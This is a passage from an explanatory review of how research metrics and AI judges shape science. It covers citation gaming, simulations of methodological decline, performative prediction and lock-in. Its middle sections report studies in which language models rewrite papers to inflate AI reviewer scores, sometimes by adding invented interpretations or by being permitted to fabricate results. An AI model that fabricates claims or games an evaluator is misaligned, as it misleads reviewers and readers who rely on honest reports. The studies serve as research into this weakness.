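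One possible remedy is to give more credit for better publications, as Norway does. *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?* (Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch, 2016) compared Norway's system with Australia's and concluded that Norway's worked better. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* (2017) replies that the 2016 article's own evidence contradicts this conclusion.

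### Salary bonuses in Spain

Since 1989, Spain has paid researchers salary bonuses for publishing in prestigious journals, roughly the top third in each field. Butler cites a 2003 study by Jiménez-Contreras, Anegón and López-Cózar, which found that Spanish output in indexed journals rose well above its long-term trend. The policy achieved its stated aims of raising productivity and making Spanish research more international.

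The evidence for cause and effect is weaker for Spain than for Australia, because Butler describes a comparison with Spain's own earlier trend, and other changes, such as growth in research budgets, could also have raised output. Still, researchers in both countries produced more of whatever the rules paid for. Spain's bonuses encouraged them to publish in prominent journals, while Australia's formula gave them no reason to prefer one journal to another. Neither result shows whether the research became sounder.

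### Self-citation in Italy

Under rules Italy introduced from 2011, academics need a national qualification to become professors, and in many fields they have to pass thresholds on three indicators, some of them based on citations. *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation* (2019) explains that the citation indicators include self-citations, so researchers can improve their figures by citing their own work.

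Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019) looked for an effect at the national level by comparing the G10 group of industrial countries from 2000 to 2016. They defined a country's "inwardness" as the share of all citations to its research that come from papers by researchers in that country. Italy's inwardness began to rise unusually fast in the years after the new rules and became the highest in the group, overall and in most fields.

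The timing and the comparison with other countries suggest that the rules had an effect. But inwardness also counts citations to colleagues elsewhere in Italy, and it doesn't distinguish strategic citations from sincere ones. Baccini and colleagues think the most likely explanation is widespread strategic citing, including "citation clubs" whose members cite one another. According to Physics Today's *Researchers in Italy are increasingly citing researchers in Italy*, Baccini accepts that better Italian research could also explain the rise, but found no solid evidence for this.

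*The false myth of the rise in self-citations* (2019) rejects the whole interpretation and credits the evaluations with a large increase in the impact of Italian research. It relies on a database of about 100,000 of the world's top scientists. That database is poorly suited to detecting gaming, because scientists of that rank would easily pass a promotion threshold and have much less to gain from a few extra citations than a researcher just below it.

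Evidence on individual professors is more informative. *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (2021) reports that their self-citation rate rose by an average of 9.5 per cent after the rules came in, other factors being equal. A professor who used to cite ten of their own works in each paper would now cite about eleven. At five papers a year, this adds about five citations a year, which could matter to a professor close to a threshold.

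More than 41 per cent of the professors did not increase their self-citation rate. The others must have raised theirs by about 16 per cent on average (9.5 divided by 0.59), or more if some professors cut back. So a measure that is easy to game can mislead even if only some people game it, because it favours them over equally good colleagues who don't.

### How poor methods can spread without cheating

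None of these studies can show what the researchers intended. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argue that intentions may not matter much. If laboratories differ in their methods, some methods lead to more publications, and successful laboratories train the people who start new ones, then the methods that produce the most papers will spread. These methods may be poor even if everyone uses them in good faith.

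Smaldino and McElreath tested this argument in a computer model of 100 laboratories. Each has a level of effort *e*, from 1 to 100, which stands for how rigorous its methods are. In each time step, a laboratory starts a new study with probability

1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*,

so careful laboratories complete fewer studies. In their main simulations, laboratories test ideas of which only one in ten is true. They correctly confirm a true idea with probability *W*, which is 0.8, and wrongly confirm a false one with probability

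*W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*).

Journals publish every confirmation of a new idea and no failures to confirm one. The formulas give these results for three levels of effort:

| Effort | Chance of starting a study | Chance of confirming a false idea | Papers per 100 steps | Share of papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62% | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76% | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 68 | 88% |

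The least careful laboratory in the table publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one. Most of the extra publications are false findings, which are easy to produce and look the same as true ones when submitted to a journal.

After each step, one laboratory closes and a new one opens. The model picks ten laboratories at random, and the one with the most credit for publications becomes the new laboratory's parent. The new laboratory inherits its parent's effort, sometimes with a small random change. All the laboratories began with an effort of 75. Over a million steps, effort fell and false findings increased, although no laboratory in the model cheated or tried to publish more.

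Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat one another's studies. A laboratory whose finding did not hold up lost 100 times the credit the finding had earned, but effort still declined. When they fixed the share of repeat studies at 50 per cent, far above the rate in any real field, the decline slowed but did not stop. Unless other laboratories check every finding several times, some careless laboratories escape the penalty, and they publish so much that they have the most successors.

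*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes an independent reconstruction of the model. The programmer wrote new code before looking at the original, and this uncovered an error that did not overturn the main conclusion. The original program had ignored changes in how often each laboratory repeated others' work. In the corrected version, laboratories at first switched almost entirely to repeating studies, because journals accepted these whatever the result. But they did so carelessly, and once effort had fallen far enough, new false findings brought greater rewards.

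The model shows that the argument is consistent but doesn't measure how strong the effect is in real science. One laboratory in a hundred is replaced at each step, so a million steps amount to about 10,000 turnovers of the population, which would take far longer than modern science has existed. The speed also depends on how often methods change, a rate the modellers chose. Real employers can look at a candidate's methods as well as the number of papers. As real-world evidence, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. For small effects, power in the social and behavioural sciences averaged 0.24 and did not improve between 1960 and 2011, despite repeated complaints. This fits the model, though habit and the cost of large studies could also explain it.

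Changes to the rewards could slow the decline. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* presents a later version of the model, which supports both remedies named in the title.

An AI judge's scores could have the same effect as publication counts in the model. If the scores decided which laboratories got grants, the funded laboratories would train more students, and the habits that had earned high scores would spread, even if nobody knew which habits were being rewarded. This process would favour rigour if the judge reliably marked down weak methods, but the tests with planted errors suggest that it detects flaws only some of the time.

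### Rewriting papers for AI reviewers

Researchers can raise their publication count only by publishing another paper, and a self-citation doesn't help them until the paper containing it appears. But they can get an AI score for a draft within minutes, revise the draft and have it scored again. Baumann and colleagues tested how much an automatic rewrite could raise such a score. They use the term "paper laundering" for cosmetic changes that raise the score without improving the science.

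They took 60 random submissions to ICLR 2026 and gave a language model each paper's source text and an AI review of it. The model rewrote the paper for about 25 cents, without human supervision or new experiments. AI reviewers then scored the result. They tested 24 combinations of two rewriting models, three reviewing models and four sets of instructions.

Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination. GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, perhaps because GPT models had done the rewriting. Most of the edits were stylistic. Baumann and colleagues found that the more substantial ones mostly added invented material, such as interpretations that the experiments did not support.

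The papers also became more alike. Baumann and colleagues turned each abstract and introduction into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, then measured the similarity of every pair. Average similarity rose from 0.497 to 0.529, or by 6.5 per cent. They report 6,903 pairs, the number that 118 texts would make, whereas 60 papers make only 1,770, so the comparison may include two versions of most papers. Pairs of versions of the same paper would still be less than 1 per cent of the total, too few to explain much of the increase.

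If every author rewrote their paper this way and gained the same 0.45 points, the ranking would not change, and authors would have spent a little money to make their papers more uniform. The ranking would change if only some authors did it, or if some papers gained more than others. Careful authors who refuse to let a model alter their claims would then fall behind.

Authors can also try to manipulate AI reviewers deliberately, which most conferences forbid.

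### Ten rounds of revision

In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) simulated repeated revision by authors on a larger scale. They used 984 papers submitted in 2024 and 2025 to the shared review system of the main computational linguistics conferences, about a third of which were rejected. One open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed each paper, edited it in response to the review, and reviewed it again, for ten rounds.

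They tried three kinds of editing. The first allowed only cosmetic changes. The second followed the approach of Baumann and colleagues, but without the instructions that might encourage deeper changes. The third let the model do anything that might get the paper accepted, even invent results. For comparison, the model also rescored the unedited papers ten times. The table shows how the overall score changed from start to end.

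| Editing | Lower score | Same score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 45% | 27% |
| Cosmetic changes only | 22% | 42% | 36% |
| Similar to Baumann and colleagues | 25% | 44% | 31% |
| Anything allowed | 28% | 36% | 36% |

Scores rose for 36 per cent of papers after cosmetic editing, but they also rose for 27 per cent with no editing, because the model's scores vary. The editing therefore produced about nine extra increases and prevented about six decreases per hundred papers. The effect was stronger for rejected papers, where scores rose for 42 per cent and fell for 19 per cent.

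The random variation could also mislead authors. Someone who revised a paper ten times and saw its score rise would naturally credit the revisions, although more than a quarter of papers would have risen without them.

Hatzel and colleagues found no statistically significant effect from the second kind of editing, and they present this as a contrast with Baumann and colleagues' result. The two findings conflict less than this suggests. Hatzel and colleagues used a strict significance threshold of 0.001, and the p-value for this kind of editing was 0.012, so chance alone would produce a gain at least this large about once in eighty tries. The effect was in the same direction as Baumann and colleagues' but very small. The studies also used different papers, reviewing models and scales, and the earlier study's instructions left more room for substantial changes.

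Allowing the model to invent results helped less than Hatzel and colleagues expected. The model rarely made much use of this permission, possibly because of its safety training, and the changes may have introduced contradictions that the next review penalised. This is only mildly reassuring, because a determined person might invent results more effectively.

In the simulation, the same model edited and judged the papers, which gave authors an advantage. Real authors usually don't know which model or instructions a conference will use, and Hatzel and colleagues did not test whether the gains carry over to another reviewer. In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, the gains did carry over to Claude, which comes from a different company than the models that rewrote the papers.

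Both experiments show what authors could do, but not how many do it or how many would if an AI score decided their funding. Real authors do respond to AI feedback. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 NeurIPS trial of an AI assistant that checked papers against the conference's guidelines, after which 70 per cent of the authors surveyed revised their papers, though they may only have been correcting real omissions. The Italian figures are a better guide to behaviour under pressure because those researchers' careers could depend on citations, and a large minority still did not respond.

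### Whether revision improves the paper

Authors can reasonably reply that a paper revised in response to criticism may deserve its higher score. If a review points out that a paper doesn't state its sample size, adding the number helps readers judge the evidence. A sound paper in awkward English may also score lower than it deserves, and if AI editing fixes the language, the new score is more accurate.

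The best evidence for this reply comes from APRES, Zhao and colleagues' system for rewriting papers to score better on criteria that predict citations. It revises each paper for up to 120 steps and blocks edits to tables. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 364 papers. For each paper, three machine learning researchers or engineers chose the better of the original and revised versions without knowing which was which.

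| Votes for the revised version | Pairs of papers |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 174 |
| 2 of 3 | 113 |
| 1 of 3 | 65 |
| 0 of 3 | 12 |

The majority preferred the revision in 287 pairs, or 79 per cent. All three readers preferred it in 174 pairs, compared with about 46 expected if they had chosen at random. The readers were people who would normally use such papers, so their preference is strong evidence that the revisions did more than improve an AI judge's ratings.

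But a preference for the revised version doesn't show that it is more accurate. Human readers also respond to confident, polished prose, and the study did not ask them to check the text against the experiments. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the system may have introduced subtle inaccuracies despite its instructions to change only the presentation. The system also can't see figures, so it could reword a result so that it no longer matches the graph.

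The APRES scores give another reason for caution. Zhao and colleagues expected rewriting to help borderline papers more than clearly rejected ones, whose problems often lie in the research. With one language model, borderline papers gained 3.33 points and clearly rejected papers gained 2.98. With another, borderline papers gained 2.86 points and clearly rejected papers gained 3.34. The rejected papers started and finished lower, and they had more room to rise. Still, their scores rose about as much as those of borderline papers, even though new wording probably could not fix their main problems.

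Baumann and colleagues accept that AI can make papers more readable, but object to fully automatic changes that nobody checks, since the author is responsible for every claim. They add that clearer papers could still do harm collectively if everyone converges on the style that one kind of reviewer prefers. This second objection is speculative, because a 6.5 per cent increase in the similarity of texts doesn't show that the ideas in them have become less varied. Some uniformity is also useful, such as a standard place to report sample sizes.

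The most direct way to test whether a higher score reflects a better paper is to have human experts review both versions blind. They would rate soundness separately from clarity and check whether each claim still matches the data. If the AI score rises much more than the experts' ratings, the extra gain probably comes from something only the AI scores highly. Hatzel and colleagues call for a study in which people review both versions of many papers.

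Researchers could also test whether a revision is clearer by asking readers questions about the method. People who read a clearer revision should answer more of them correctly than people who read the original. Another test is to revise papers with known errors, such as wrong statistics, and leave the errors in. If a paper's soundness score still goes up, the increase can't reflect an improvement in soundness.

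## How scores can shape the evidence used to check them

A funder that wants to check its AI judge will usually look at what became of the projects it chose. If they produced well-cited papers and their leaders won further grants, the judge seems to have picked well. But some of that success may have come from being picked. The feedback loop behind this worry has four links:

1. A score affects which papers a conference or journal accepts, or which projects a funder pays for.
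2. Acceptance or funding brings money, status and visibility.
3. These raise a researcher's output, citations and chances of further grants.
4. Developers use the resulting records to train the next judge or to test it.

Researchers have measured parts of the second and third links, but only for decisions that people made. There is a little evidence on the first link when AI is involved, and the fourth is already normal practice. The claim that all four links connect when the judge is an AI is an inference.

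### Grants that lead to more grants

Early success can make later success more likely, even among people of equal ability. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more. The effect is hard to demonstrate because people who win early grants may simply be better researchers.

A regression-discontinuity design avoids this problem by comparing people on either side of a cut-off. Suppose a funder ranks 200 applicants and can afford 50 grants. Applicant 50 gets one and applicant 51 doesn't, although a slightly different panel could easily have swapped them. If the grant made no difference, later success would change only gradually from one rank to the next. A sudden jump between 50 and 51 is therefore good evidence that the grant caused it.

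*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) applied this design to Dutch grants of €250,000 for recent PhD graduates. The programme suited the method because every winner had a higher score than every loser. The table compares applicants within two ranks of the funding line.

| | Narrow losers | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
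| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Were full professors 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Neighbouring ranks elsewhere in the list showed no such difference in mid-career grants. Among those who applied again, about 25 per cent of the narrow losers won, compared with 44 per cent of the narrow winners. If the winners who applied had succeeded only at the losers' rate, about 15 per cent of all narrow winners would have won a mid-career grant, instead of 26 per cent. So the winners' extra applications explain roughly a third of the gap. The rest may exist because an earlier grant impresses reviewers, or because the first grant gave winners time to write better proposals.

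Publications and citations did not jump at the line, so the first grant distorted later funding records without visibly distorting citation records. A judge that learns from past winners, as the "la Caixa" Foundation's system did, is exposed to this distortion, but one that learns from citations may not be, at least in this programme.

The design measures the effect only near the cut-off, and the gap can be much smaller at other funders. It also needs a sharp cut-off, which many selection processes lack. For ICLR, *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) estimated the score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance and looked at papers within half a standard deviation of that score. These papers' chances of acceptance still ranged from about 12 to 86 per cent, so the accepted and rejected ones were not interchangeable.

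### How journals and prizes raise citations

The evidence that acceptance affects citations is stronger. In *The impact factor's Matthew effect*, Larivière and Gingras (2009) compared papers that had each been published in two journals. They found that the copy in the journal with the higher impact factor (roughly, its average citations per article) received about twice as many citations. The copies had identical content, so quality can't explain the difference. But duplicate papers are rare and might not represent other papers.

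A comparison that covers ordinary papers comes from Traag (2019), in *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations*. Many physicists and mathematicians post a preprint before a journal publishes the paper, and the citations it collects in the meantime can't depend on the journal's name. Traag had 727,186 preprints with published versions and extended the citation model of Wang, Song and Barabási, in which a paper's appeal determines its eventual total. In Traag's version, publication multiplies the appeal φ by a factor θ that depends on the journal. The long-run total is then about

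m(e^(φθ) − 1).

With *m* at 30, a paper with φ = 0.27 would get about 9 citations if it were only a preprint and about 197 in a journal with θ = 7.5. These values are close to those in Traag's example of a physics paper in *Nature* that has about 200 citations but would have had fewer than ten as a preprint. The exact numbers are very uncertain, and the model assumes that a journal helps all its papers equally.

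Traag also found that prominent journals choose papers that would have attracted more citations anyway. A journal's impact had an average correlation of 0.54 with the typical appeal of its papers and 0.45 with its multiplier. A paper's citation count therefore reflects both the paper itself and an editor's decision to publish it. Traag thinks improvements made during peer review are unlikely to explain much, because the published text usually differs little from the preprint.

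Publicity has a similar effect. *Science of science* (2022) describes a study of a three-month period when the *New York Times* did not appear but its editors still selected stories. The study compared research papers the editors chose during that period with those whose coverage reached readers, and found that coverage raised citations by 73 per cent. Even a request to review a paper can lead people to cite its author, but the effect is tiny. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025) estimated that an author gained about one extra citation a year for every 35 to 47 researchers who saw such a request.

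Status alone also seems to add fairly little. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) counted citations to papers that biomedical scientists had published before the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research organisation, appointed them as investigators. The money and prestige of the appointment could not have improved those papers. They matched each one with a very similar paper by an unsuccessful contender, whose citations had followed almost the same trend. According to MIT News' *How the Matthew effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity*, the appointment raised citations 12 per cent above the expected level, and the boost did not last long.

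The effect looked considerably larger when Azoulay and colleagues controlled for the quality of the scientists but not of the individual papers. Many claims about cumulative advantage use this cruder comparison, so they probably overstate it. But the effect was greater for papers that appeared in less prominent journals, covered new areas or spanned several fields, presumably because readers rely more on reputation when they can't easily judge the work. If so, citations are most distorted for unfamiliar research, where funders also most need help.

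### From past decisions to the next judge

Citations that reflect earlier decisions can easily enter an AI judge's training data. Tong and colleagues trained Scientific Judge only on pairs of papers with clear differences in citations. Suppose two equally good papers would each get 40 citations in an ordinary journal, but a prominent journal publishes one of them and doubles its total to 80. The pair then qualifies for the training data, and the paper with 80 citations is labeled as clearly better. The controls for author, date and topic don't remove this effect, because they don't hold the journal constant.

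The judge is given only titles, abstracts and dates, so it can't directly learn to prefer papers from *Nature*. If journals chose papers at random, the extra citations that come from appearing in a prominent journal would be noise, and enough training pairs would average it out. A consistent preference among editors would not average out. If editors at prominent journals favour bold claims, for example, bold papers will get extra citations, and the judge will learn the editors' preference as if the whole research community shared it.

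Other training outcomes are themselves decisions. Zhu and colleagues, for example, ask models to predict awards, which a committee chooses. They also cite a finding that prize-winning topics attract 37 per cent more new researchers. Those researchers might cite other papers on the topic, so a prize could raise the citations of work that no committee considered.

The same problem affects tests of existing judges. Akella and colleagues measured how well AI and human scores correlated with citations over five years. The best correlation for an AI model was 0.21, compared with 0.14 for the human scores. If acceptance raises citations, and the sample includes rejected papers, such a test favours whichever scores decided acceptance. Here those were the human scores, so the test may understate the AI model's lead. Once an AI judge makes the decisions, the same test will favour the AI.

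### The rejected projects that nobody carries out

A paper's citations may be distorted, but a rejected project often has no outcome at all. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem because the decision determines which outcomes (labels) anyone can observe. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of credit scores, where a bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it grants the loan and the applicant accepts. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) calls the medical version verification bias. If doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients they suspect of having a disease, the patients they overlooked never show up as mistakes.

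A biased judge can look good, as a hypothetical example shows. A funder receives 100 proposals, 50 on popular topics and 50 on unfamiliar ones, and 20 in each group would succeed if funded. The judge assesses the popular topics well but gives every unfamiliar proposal a low score. The funder supports the 20 highest-scoring proposals.

| Topic | Proposals | Would succeed | Funded | Funded and succeeded | Rejected but would have succeeded |
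|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 50 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Unfamiliar | 50 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 20 | 16 | 24 |

The funder can observe only the funded projects, and 80 per cent of them succeed. It can't observe the last column, so it doesn't know that the judge missed 24 of the 40 good proposals, including every good one on an unfamiliar topic. Ten more rounds like this would make the funder more confident in the 80 per cent figure without giving it any information about the good proposals the judge missed.

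If developers train a new judge on these results, it will have no examples of unfamiliar projects that worked. It will have to extrapolate from the popular ones, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that such extrapolation may be wrong. No one can measure whether people or machines are more accurate on cases without outcomes. The funder could learn how such cases turn out by supporting a few rejected proposals chosen at random, at some cost.

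Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, notes that studies of grant review usually have scores for every application but outcomes only for the funded ones. One such study tested whether projects that divided reviewers later got more citations, but it could follow only the 227 funded applications out of 2,063. Many of the applications that divided reviewers were probably among the 1,836 rejected.

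Occasionally a funder gets extra money and can see how proposals below its usual cutoff perform. American stimulus spending let the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute fund 165 grants that its ranking would otherwise have excluded, alongside 458 that met the normal standard. The two groups had similar citation impact relative to their cost. Wang points out that finding no clear difference doesn't prove the groups were equally good. The result also can't show what the proposals that stayed unfunded would have produced.

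### Stable predictions and good ones

A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative. In its example, a bank charges a borrower a high interest rate because it thinks they are likely to default, which makes default more likely. The bank's records then appear to confirm its judgement.

Perdomo and colleagues describe a model by its parameters θ and write D(θ) for the data that result when people act on its predictions. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures the model's error on a case Z. They distinguish two kinds of model:

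- A stable model θ_S has the lowest average loss on D(θ_S), the data that its own use produces. Retraining it on those data gives the same model again.
- An optimal model θ_O has the lowest average loss when each model is tested on the data that its own use would produce.

A judge can be stable without being useful. Suppose a funder can support one of two topics each year. Topic A would yield 60 citations with funding, topic B would yield 80, and either would yield 20 without it. If a judge predicts 60 for A and 20 for B, the funder supports A and both predictions come true, so retraining on the results doesn't change the judge. A judge that predicted 20 for A and 80 for B would also be exactly right every year, but the funder would get 20 more citations. Both judges are optimal as well as stable if we measure only the accuracy of their predictions. To tell them apart, the funder also has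 to measure what its money achieved.

A simple case from Perdomo and colleagues shows how a loop can exaggerate a real difference. We can apply it to two kinds of project, which without any influence from predictions would succeed 60 and 40 per cent of the time. Each is μ = 0.1 away from one half. A judge predicts success rates of 0.5 + θ and 0.5 − θ, and funders' reactions move the true rates to

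0.5 + μ + εθ and 0.5 − μ − εθ,

where ε is the strength of the influence. If ε is 0.25 and the first judge uses θ = 0.1, the true gap from one half becomes 0.125. A judge retrained on those results uses 0.125, the next uses about 0.131, and the series settles at μ/(1 − ε), or 0.133. The loop has turned 60 and 40 per cent into about 63 and 37, and then it stops.

The optimal model in this example uses μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.2. It predicts success rates of 70 and 30 per cent, but the true rates become only 65 and 35. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's because lopsided outcomes are easier to predict than even ones. Rewarding a judge only for accuracy can therefore favour one that widens the difference between two kinds of research.

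In this case the stable and optimal models are at least fairly similar. Perdomo and colleagues proved that they stay close when predictions have a weak enough influence and the loss meets certain technical conditions. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) used a mathematical example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* to show that when the influence is stronger, a stable model can have the largest error of all the available models. They compare this situation to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas repeated and take the repetition as a sign that the ideas are right.

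In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that developers can always find predictions that match the outcomes those predictions help to cause. But such predictions may explain none of the differences between outcomes. For example, a judge might give every proposal a 50 per cent chance of success, and a funder might respond by giving every applicant half the money they need. If every project then succeeds half the time, the predictions are exactly right but don't help anyone choose. If the judge had identified the strong projects and the funder had paid for those in full, the predictions could have been both correct and useful.

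The loop doesn't require applicants to game the score. In the funding example, it would occur even if the researchers on both topics ignored the judge completely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) cautions against treating performative prediction as just another name for Goodhart's law.

### Three objections to the loop

Rejected papers often appear elsewhere, so a conference's mistakes remain visible in a way that a funder's do not. Wang found later citation records for 69.8 per cent of 10,625 papers that ICLR had rejected. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), by contrast, reports that 71 per cent of papers rejected by ICLR disappear from the scholarly record. The two studies used different samples and different ways of matching papers to later records, and a rejected paper is easy to miss if its title has changed. Wang did extra matching and excluded withdrawn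 papers, which may explain some of the difference.

The traceable papers can still be used to check a conference's rejections. Wang's traceable papers with the best average review scores later had more citations than a random selection, so reviewers' scores helped predict citations even among rejected papers. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) used authors' own rankings of their submissions to a conference. Papers that their authors ranked highly averaged 27.4 citations if accepted and 12.4 if rejected, and accepted papers with low rankings averaged 13.8, close to the figure for the highly ranked rejections.

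The objection is therefore fairly strong for papers, though rejection may also have made them somewhat less visible. It is much weaker for grants. A researcher who is turned down for one grant may find another, but a clinical trial or a new telescope usually can't go ahead without funding.

Another objection is that citations come from researchers all over the world, most of whom have never heard of a particular funder's AI judge. This helps when venues that use an AI judge handle a small share of papers, but much less when they handle a large share. Suppose a paper gets 20 citations if its first venue accepts it and 10 if not. Some venues use an AI judge that accepts every paper on a popular topic and rejects every paper on an unfamiliar one, while the rest accept half of all papers regardless of topic. If the venues with the AI judge handle 5 per cent of papers, popular topics will average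 15.25 citations per paper and unfamiliar ones 14.75, a gap of about 3 per cent. If they handle half, the averages will be 17.5 and 12.5, a gap of 40 per cent.

A small network like CRANE could hardly distort worldwide citation data on its own, but a tool that a large publisher uses for thousands of journals might, as might many separate tools with similar errors. Worldwide data also do not protect a funder that trains its AI judge on its own past decisions.

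The third objection, that human review already has this loop, is largely correct. The studies of Dutch grants, American prizes and journals all concern human decisions, and nobody has shown that the loop would be stronger with AI. It could be weaker if the AI judge reads anonymous proposals, because it then can't directly reward applicants for earlier grants the way a human panel with their CVs can.

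The growth of AI-written applications may also strengthen the feedback loop in human funding decisions. Trattner and LaRosa discuss a proposal by Rees and Wilsdon to give more weight to research teams and their previous work, since polished text now reveals less about an applicant. Rees and Wilsdon recognise the danger of cumulative advantage and suggest protections such as ring-fenced funding. But Trattner and LaRosa warn that a track record partly reflects who had the money to do the work. A funder that abandons AI scores in favour of track records could increase the feedback.

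The best reason to expect AI to make things worse is that many institutions may use the same judge. Their decisions would then all favor the kinds of work it scores highly, and the resulting citations would seem to show broad agreement.

### Whether anyone has observed the full loop

No study has yet traced the complete loop with an AI judge in it. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of research on AI in scholarly publishing, looked for a case in which a particular AI-influenced paper or review changed a later system and that system then changed a later decision. It found systems that reuse papers, reviews and citations, but no case that had been traced from start to finish.

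The best evidence on the first link is from ICLR 2024. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) compared pairs of papers with similar topics, reviews and scores, where only one paper in each pair had received a review that was probably AI-assisted. The paper with that review was 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, or 4.9 points if its scores were borderline. The study inferred which reviews involved AI, and reviewers may have used it only to improve their wording. The result shows that AI involvement can affect decisions, but not that an AI judge's ranking did.

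Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*, tested a shorter loop that leaves out funding and citations. They trained a small open model on ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2023 and had it review the 2024 papers. Then they trained successors on different mixtures of these AI reviews and the conference's official ones. With only official reviews, the successor gave a rating of 3 in 20.1 per cent of its reviews and a 6 in 33.4 per cent. With only AI reviews, the figures were 11.2 and 40.0 per cent. Its separate reviews of the same paper also became about 11 per cent more alike.

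The successor matched the official recommendations 72.5 per cent of the time after training on AI reviews, slightly less than the 74.6 per cent it achieved after training on official ones. Someone who checked only accuracy might not notice that low ratings had become much rarer. The experiment shows that one generation of judges can pass on a narrower range of ratings to the next, though it used a single small model and no real decisions depended on the ratings.

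Observing the full loop would take detailed records and several years. Researchers would need to know which scores changed which decisions, follow both accepted and rejected work until citations or further grants had built up, and find out whether records of those outcomes were used to build a later judge. The "la Caixa" Foundation's screening system would be a good place to start because it is already a few years old.

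## When errors persist and when they correct themselves

A feedback loop can distort a measure without making the distortion permanent. Whether an AI judge's errors last depends on how strongly one round of decisions affects the next, and on whether anything outside the loop counteracts the errors. Since the 1980s, economists have studied a similar question about why people keep using inferior technologies.

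### How a keyboard became the standard

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) traced the usual keyboard layout to an early typewriter whose moving parts tended to jam. Later machines avoided the problem, and some had more sensible layouts. But typists had begun learning to touch-type on QWERTY machines in the late 1880s. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, new typists learned the layout most offices had, and by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY.

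David names three reasons a keyboard layout persists. A typewriter is useful only with a typist who knows its layout, a layout becomes cheaper to use as more people adopt it, and retraining typists is expensive. AI scoring could have counterparts to all three. Applicants learn to write for a particular judge, its scores become more useful for comparison as more institutions use it, and a researcher who has spent ten years on a topic can't easily switch to another. David also noticed that manufacturers adapted their machines to typists' habits because the keys were cheaper to change. A funder can likewise replace its AI judge quickly, but not the careers, laboratories and records that the old judge helped to shape.

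Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, put the general argument into a mathematical model, and Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives a version with numbers. Technology A is worth 10 points to its first user and gains a point for every ten people who adopt it. Technology B starts at 4 points but gains three for every ten. The first user picks A, and so does everyone afterwards, because B has no users and is still worth only 4. Each user makes the best choice available at the time, but after 90 adoptions A is worth 19 points, while B would have been worth 31.

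Arthur found that when technologies become more attractive as more people adopt them, minor early events can decide which one wins, the market can settle on an inferior option, and small subsidies may not shift it. If technologies instead become less attractive with adoption, market shares settle at a predictable and efficient level.

### What counts as lock-in

Lock-in is a state that a system returns to after a small disturbance, even though a better state was possible. A bias alone is not lock-in, because a funder that discovers it may be able to correct it in the next round. Feedback is a process that can strengthen an error, preserve it or let it fade. Lock-in also differs from a bad habit, which a person would gain by dropping, because a person who changes alone under lock-in loses. For example, a typist who learns a better keyboard layout finds few machines that have it, and an applicant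 who ignores the funder's AI judge may lose the grant.

Proxy lock-in can be harder to correct than keyboard lock-in because typists could try a rival keyboard, while a funder may never learn what its rejected projects would have found.

Puffert describes the main objections, made by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis. They argued that the experiments favouring the rival Dvorak keyboard were dubious, and cited studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. They also argued that people who can foresee a bad outcome and coordinate will usually avoid it. For example, the owner of technology B could sell it cheaply at first and recover the money later. A reference article on FindLaw therefore reserves the term for cases where a better alternative exists, people know about it and switching is fairly cheap.

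Most proxy lock-in would fail that test, because nobody would know that the alternative was better. Puffert replies to the critics that real cases of lock-in typically involve imperfect foresight, and this is surely true of research. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) argues that expectations can make matters worse. If researchers expect a judge to stay in use, they have more reason to build their careers around it. Still, the critics are right to ask for evidence that the alternative is better. Neglected topics produce little such evidence, so a claim of lock-in is hard to prove or refute.

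### Two topics of equal merit

A small model shows when an early lead grows. Two topics have equal merit, and topic A starts with a share *s* = 0.55 of the funding. Its share in the following year is

*s*^*k* / (*s*^*k* + (1 − *s*)^*k*),

where *k* measures how strongly one year's funding affects the next.

| Year | *k* = 2 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
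| 2 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

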